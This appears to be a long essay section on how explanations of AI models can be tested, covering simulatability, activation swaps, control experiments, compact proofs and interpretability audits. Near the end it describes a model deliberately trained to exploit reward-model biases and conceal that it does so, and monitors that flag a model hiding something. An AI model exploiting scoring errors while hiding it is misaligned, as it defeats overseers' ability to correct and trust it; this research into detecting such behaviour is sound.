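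Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. A mechanism includes how the parts work together as well as what each part does, and a million labelled neurons form about 500 billion pairs. Tigges and colleagues do trace how neurons influence one another, but labelling every neuron would still fall far short of explaining the whole model.

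The neuron studies therefore address the worry about concepts better than the worry about size. They suggest that people can name what many parts of a language model do, but they don't show that anyone could follow all of those parts at once.

### A partial answer to a particular question

Most people who want an explanation don't want the whole mechanism. In the Dallas example, the question was whether Claude used Texas as an intermediate step to reach "Austin", and swapping one feature provided much of the answer.

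Developers sometimes train models to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems. They usually test such a model by asking it questions about the subject, and it passes if it gets them wrong. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the neurons of such models and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who looked only at the answers would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. The researchers didn't need to know how the rest of the model worked to discover this.

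The same study found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind's researchers found something similar with sparse autoencoders. Someone who only needs accurate detection may do better with a detector that people can't understand.

A partial account can also give people false confidence, which Barez and colleagues count among the risks of the whole approach. Researchers can guard against this by claiming no more than their experiments show.

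Google DeepMind accepts that it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, "in a strictly technical sense", but doesn't rule out that others might succeed with enough time and money. That is only a practical concession. The team also concedes two points of principle. It says that it doesn't need a near-complete account to make AI safe, and that it no longer thinks methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous than those that don't. These concessions contradict Kästner and Crook, who claim that only a search for mechanisms will show how a network works as a whole. Google DeepMind could reply that it doesn't need to know this.

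Anthropic's team has conceded less. Lindsey says that a complete account has proved difficult, which is a point about the effort required, while the expected decline of written reasoning makes looking inside models more important than before. The change of course does not mean that Amodei's target for 2027 has lapsed, since a company might detect most problems in its models without a full account of any model.

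Both teams were deciding how to spend their time on safety, and a method can be useful without explaining anything, so their decisions don't settle what an explanation is. If an explanation must give the complete mechanism, no large model's output has one today, and these two teams are no longer trying to provide one. If it only needs to give the part of the mechanism that bears on the question, researchers can sometimes provide one, as they nearly did in the capital of Texas example.

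Much of the work that has replaced the old goal will not meet even the narrower requirement. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn a model's activations into text, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence. Such a monitor can warn that a model seems to be hiding something without giving the steps that led there. People who act on the warning will have to judge the monitor by how often it has been right, as they would a radiologist or a mammography system.

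## What each standard of explanation would have to pass

Someone who judges a monitor by its record can say in advance what would count against it, such as missing more than one deception in ten. People who offer an explanation should also be able to say in advance what would count against it. The answer depends on what they think an explanation is for.

### Predicting the next answer

If a coherent account is enough, someone who has it should be able to predict what the model does next. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested people on this in 2020 with a two-phase design. Participants predict a model's outputs, see explanations, and predict again. The explanations fail if the second predictions are no better than the first. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows the same design, with both people and language models as the predictors.

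The new inputs have to differ from the one explained, because an explanation can reveal the answer to the original question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) therefore used related questions. GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled the reader about the model.

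Chen and colleagues define an explanation's *precision* as the share of such expectations that the model fulfils. On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. They also asked people to rate how convincing the explanations were, and the correlation between these ratings and precision was only 0.01. Agreement between raters was much higher, at 0.39, so noise in the ratings doesn't account for the result. A second measure, *generality*, is the variety of questions an explanation helps to answer. An explanation that applied to only a narrow range of questions could be perfectly precise but nearly useless.

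Precision has no baseline, though. A reader might have predicted most of the answers without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the improvement instead:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the explanation has removed three-tenths of their errors, a gain of 0.09/0.30, or 0.3.

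Mayne and colleagues asked 18 language models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to resign. Another language model saw the answer and predicted what the first model would say about a second patient or employee, who usually differed from the first in one or two respects. Across 7,000 such pairs, seeing the first model's explanation of its answer removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the predicting model's errors. These explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. The models therefore seem to explain themselves somewhat better than an onlooker would, whereas Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain themselves much as an onlooker would.

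But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2's options were to stay on course and kill four men or to swerve and kill four women. Its answer was to stay on course, and its explanation was a principle of not taking active measures. That was a coherent account of the answer taken alone, but when the men and women were exchanged, the model's answer was to swerve.

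The predictors in this study were language models, and the questions had two possible answers and a short list of features. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the method to longer texts by checking whether an output contains the information that the explanation led the reader to expect.

Passing the test shows that an account helps people predict, which is what defenders of coherence ask for, but not that it names the cause. An explanation that cited race would have passed for Zerilli's reoffending tool, even though the tool did not use race as an input. Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also work better than training it to explain that behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the improvement carried over to kinds of prompt they had not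 trained on. Training the models to write out the causes gave mixed results.

### Swapping an intermediate value

A test of a proposed mechanism has to involve the network's internals. In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source. The researcher then runs the base again, but replaces the activations at one place in the network with those from the source run. The proposed mechanism includes a claim about what that place represents, which the researcher can use to predict what the output should now be.

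The accuracy of the account is the share of input pairs for which it is right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\left[N(b\leftarrow s)=A(b\leftarrow s)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the set of pairs, each with a base $b$ and a source $s$. $N$ is the network's output after the swap, and $A$ is the account's output after the same swap is made in it. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't.

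Suppose a network adds three digits, and someone claims that a particular group of neurons holds the sum of the first two and that later layers add the third. A researcher runs the network on a base input of 1, 2, 3 and a source input of 4, 5, 6, then copies those neurons' activations from the source run into the base run. If the claim is right, this replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12, and the network does output 12.

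The network would also have answered 12 if those neurons held the sum of the *last* two digits, since 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. A source of 4, 0, 2 separates the two accounts, because the first predicts 4 + 0 + 3 = 7 and the second predicts 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. If the second account is true, the first will predict the network's answer correctly for only 6.7 per cent of all possible pairs. One successful swap is therefore weak evidence, and researchers need to test many pairs, chosen so that rival accounts predict different answers.

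A high score can also be easy to get. If the account predicts that 80 per cent of the swaps will leave the output unchanged, then copying neurons that have no effect on the output will score 80 per cent. Researchers should report a separate score for the pairs where the account predicts a change. Even a perfect score does not rule out other mechanisms, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues found in their tiny network.

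The result also covers only the inputs tested. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, researchers who can make a model refuse harmful requests by changing its activations still don't know whether this will work against a new jailbreak.

### A pathway the model does not normally use

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described how a successful swap can still be misleading. Researchers often swap only one pattern across many neurons and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The swap can then change the output through a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

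A small invented classifier shows how. At one layer it holds three numbers:

- $p$ is 1 if the photograph has a copyright tag, but later layers ignore it.
- $q$ is 0 for every ordinary photograph, but later layers would respond if it changed.
- $r$ is 1 if the photograph contains the shape of a horse.

The score is $r + 2q$, and the classifier outputs "horse" if the score is above 0.5. On real photographs, the classifier relies entirely on shape.

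Now someone claims that it relies on the tag, and that the pattern $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ across $p$ and $q$ carries this information. The pattern does distinguish tagged photographs from others, because $p$ does. A tagged horse has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, which gives a value of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along the pattern. An untagged car has zeros throughout. Giving the car the horse's value along the pattern changes its first two numbers to

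$$(p, q) = (0, 0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

Its score is now 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the classifier labels the car a horse, as the claim predicts. The correlation with the tag came from $p$, but the effect on the output came from $q$, and the classifier never connects the two.

Two further checks expose the mistake. Swapping $p$ alone has no effect, and neither does swapping $q$ alone, because $q$ is 0 in both photographs. Pasting a real tag onto the car also has no effect, because it changes only $p$. This second check is easy with a photograph but much harder when the claim is about something like a language model's suspicion that someone is testing it, since nobody can edit a prompt to add that suspicion without changing much else.

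### Evidence about the right variable

Eftekharizadeh's *What Would Falsify It?*, from September 2026, turns this kind of check into a general rule. For every experiment that seems to support a claim about some variable, the researcher should run a matching experiment that keeps the procedure as similar as possible but removes the identity of that variable. Only the excess counts:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

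$\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of the real intervention and $\Delta(I_0)$ the effect of the control.

The right control depends on the claim. If a few components seem to carry the influence of an expert's opinion on a model's explanation, the researcher should compare them with components of the same kind, in the same layers, that are just as important to the model in general. If copying activations from one run into another changes the explanation, copying them from a run in which the expert named a different option should change it differently. If a pattern reveals which option the expert named, altering it should change the explanation more than altering a pattern fitted to scrambled labels.

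The comparison between runs undermined one promising result. Copying activations from the stage where the model chose its answer into the stage where it explained that answer shifted the explanation stage by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying them from a run where the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from copying activations, regardless of their content.

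Eftekharizadeh also fixed the places to intervene and the pass mark before looking at the final data. To pass, the control's share of the effect had to be below one half with 95 per cent confidence. The strongest effect failed because the scrambled-label pattern reproduced most of it, although it would have passed against a random pattern with the same general geometry. In another model, an effect that looked real on the data used for design choices disappeared on the final data. The same model passed on a different intervention, but there the real edits were roughly three to twelve times as large as the control edits, and their size alone might explain the difference in effect.

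Under this rule, a failed control means that a claim is "not established", never that it is "false", because the variable might act through a pathway nobody tested. The rule therefore tests the evidence for a claim rather than the claim itself. No number of failed controls can refute the claim that a model uses the expert's opinion *somewhere*. To make that claim refutable, researchers have to specify where in the network the opinion acts and roughly how large its effect should be.

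### Choosing between accounts that pass

Two research teams published contradictory mechanisms for the same small model, both apparently valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite this case in *Evaluating Explanations* as a reason to agree on how to choose between such explanations. They collect qualities from the philosophy of science that they believe make an explanation more likely to be true, and they give the most weight to three of them when choosing between valid explanations.

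One is simplicity. Another, fruitfulness, is how probable the explanation makes results that nobody had when they devised it. The third is being hard to vary, which means that no small edit to the explanation $E$ would raise

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures the explanation's complexity. If both terms are in bits, the formula puts a price on exceptions. Suppose that adding "except at night" to an account takes 12 bits and makes the observed results eight times as probable. The gain is only 3 bits, so the exception isn't worth having. It would be worth having if it made the results a million times as probable, a gain of about 20 bits. Like Thagard's principle about extra hypotheses, this would stop listeners from patching an account for ever.

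How simple an explanation is depends on the language it is written in, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers have yet to settle on a measure of simplicity. Simplicity is also a doubtful guide to the truth about a trained network. If Google DeepMind's researchers are right that networks contain a long tail of messy rules, the simpler of two accounts may simply leave out more of them. Two accounts can also tie on these qualities, as the shape and tag accounts would for a classifier tested only on tagged horses. Fruitfulness is the safest of the three because an account is fruitful only if it succeeds on new tests.

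Ayonrinde and Jaburi also apply their list to current methods. Circuit explanations do badly on unification because researchers usually explain one task at a time and say little about how the same parts serve other tasks. The method that does best overall scores an explanation by what it allows someone to prove.

### How short a proof can be

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running such a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves how accurate it is. This takes a very long calculation but doesn't require understanding how the network works.

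Knowing the mechanism allows a shorter proof. These networks attend more to larger numbers and then copy what they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. For the inputs 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 therefore gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53 per cent, of the attention. Someone who can bound the attention and copying in general doesn't have to check every combination of inputs.

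| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Split the network into its three paths and check each | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Use the full account of attention and copying | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The last proof is about 67 million times shorter than the first. Its guarantee is weaker because the account is not exact, and the proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of whatever the account leaves out. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that more faithful accounts give better guarantees for proofs of a given length. An explanation that only sounded right would not shorten the proof without ruining the guarantee.

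Worst-case assumptions add up quickly. If a network has ten unexplained parts, each of which can shift a score by up to 0.1 in either direction, a proof must allow for a total shift of 1. Independent shifts would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.3 or less. Gross and colleagues name this buildup of worst-case assumptions as the main obstacle, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

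A weak guarantee also doesn't refute an explanation, because the score depends on the skill of the person writing the proof as well as the quality of the explanation. Without one algebraic trick for combining worst cases, the 70.2 per cent in the table would have been 34.9 per cent, even though the account of the network would have been the same.

Reliabilists have reason to like this method too, because a proof covers every input in the stated range, whereas testing on a sample leaves a margin of error. But a proof requires a precise definition of the right answer, which is easy to write when the task is to find the largest of four numbers and very hard when the task is to give an honest reply.

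### Audits with a planted answer

All these tests would be easier to judge if researchers knew the right explanation beforehand. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues built a model for which they did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the model, describe it as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on text that included invented documents about a supposed Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

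An auditor who notices the chocolate has found only one of the model's odd habits. To win, the auditor must discover that these habits exploit errors in the scoring and that the model has learned that they do.

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), some tools had let auditors win earlier rounds, but they worked by leading the auditor back to the training data. Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that AI auditors could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one that wasn't. The tool may have been mainly a way to search the documents.

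The 2026 audits removed that help. An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to the model and read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) trained on generic text. Without access to the model's training data, it found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Agents without the NLA did so in less than 3 per cent, even with other tools for looking inside the model. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The NLA helped agents see what the model's odd habits had in common, but it didn't help them find many more.

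Agents that could search the first-stage training text did well without any of this. They searched for terms like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

At a success rate of 13 per cent, ten independent audits would have about a 75 per cent chance of including at least one success, but in a real investigation nobody would know the right answer in advance, or which of the ten reports to believe. The researchers also knew from earlier work that the relevant feature could be found just before the model's midpoint, so they read activations from there. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not what lay behind them.

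A planted cause is probably easier to find than a natural one for other reasons too. It is a single cause, somebody has written it down, and narrow training may leave an unusually strong mark on the model. An ordinary model's odd habits may come from many small influences that nobody has written down. Karvonen and colleagues point out that results on planted behaviours can vary a good deal with how researchers trained the model.

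Their own results suggest that success on planted causes doesn't carry over to causes nobody planted. All three kinds of tool they tested had helped in audits of models with something planted, but none helped predict how edits would affect behaviour that nobody had planted. This held when they replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. The comparison isn't perfect, because uncovering a motive and predicting the effect of an edit are different tasks. But they also cite a study by Hase and Christopher Potts in which one method gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints and only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

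Planted secrets are therefore better for rejecting tools than for approving them. If a tool can't find a cause that someone deliberately made strong and simple, there is little reason to expect it to find a weak and complicated one.

### The horse classifier again

The copyright tag was already in the horse photographs, not planted as a test, and it went unnoticed for years. The older of the two classifiers Lapuschkin and colleagues studied shows what each test would have caught.

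The classifier looked reliable from its score on the contest's own photographs, but it might well have failed on photographs of horses from another source, without watermarks. Anyone who asked where else people would use the classifier would have had reason to run that test, even without suspecting the watermarks.

The heatmap that highlighted the tag passed one test when the edited photographs confirmed it. The heatmap should also change when someone replaces the trained weights with random ones.

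A simulatability test would count against the explanation "it responds only to the tag", because the classifier also recognises horses in photographs without a tag. "It responds to a tag, a rider or hurdles" should do better. Suppose people correctly predict the classifier's label for 12 of 20 new and edited photographs without this second explanation, and for 18 with it. They improve by 6 out of a possible 8, a normalised gain of 0.75.

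This classifier measures many small patches before summarising them, so a researcher could test the mechanism by taking the measurements of the patches that cover a tag and substituting them for those from the same corner of a car photograph. If the account is right, the score for "horse" should rise. Eftekharizadeh's rule requires a control, such as the measurements of a different piece of white text. If those raise the score just as much, the classifier responds to text in corners rather than to this tag in particular, and the explanation needs correcting.

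A compact proof is out of the question here, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a photograph of a horse.

### The tests side by side

| Standard | Test | Result that would refute the explanation | What passing still leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | People or programs predict the model's outputs on new and altered inputs, with and without the account | Predictions are no better with the account, or the account leads people to expect the wrong output | Whether the model uses what the account names, or something that goes along with it |
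| Post hoc explanation | Change the features that the explanation picks out and run the model again | The output doesn't change as the explanation implies, or the explanation stays the same when the weights are random | Which parts of the model respond to those features, and whether features that nobody changed also matter |
| Mechanism | Swap intermediate values between runs, and compare each swap with a control that removes the variable's identity | The output doesn't change as the mechanism implies, or the control changes it just as much | Whether a different mechanism would pass too, and whether this one operates on other inputs |
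| Reliability | Count errors on new cases drawn from the conditions of use (300 without an error put the rate below about 1 per cent) | The error rate exceeds a limit set beforehand, which refutes the claim that the model is reliable, since there is no explanation to refute | Why the model errs, whom its errors affect, and what happens when conditions change |
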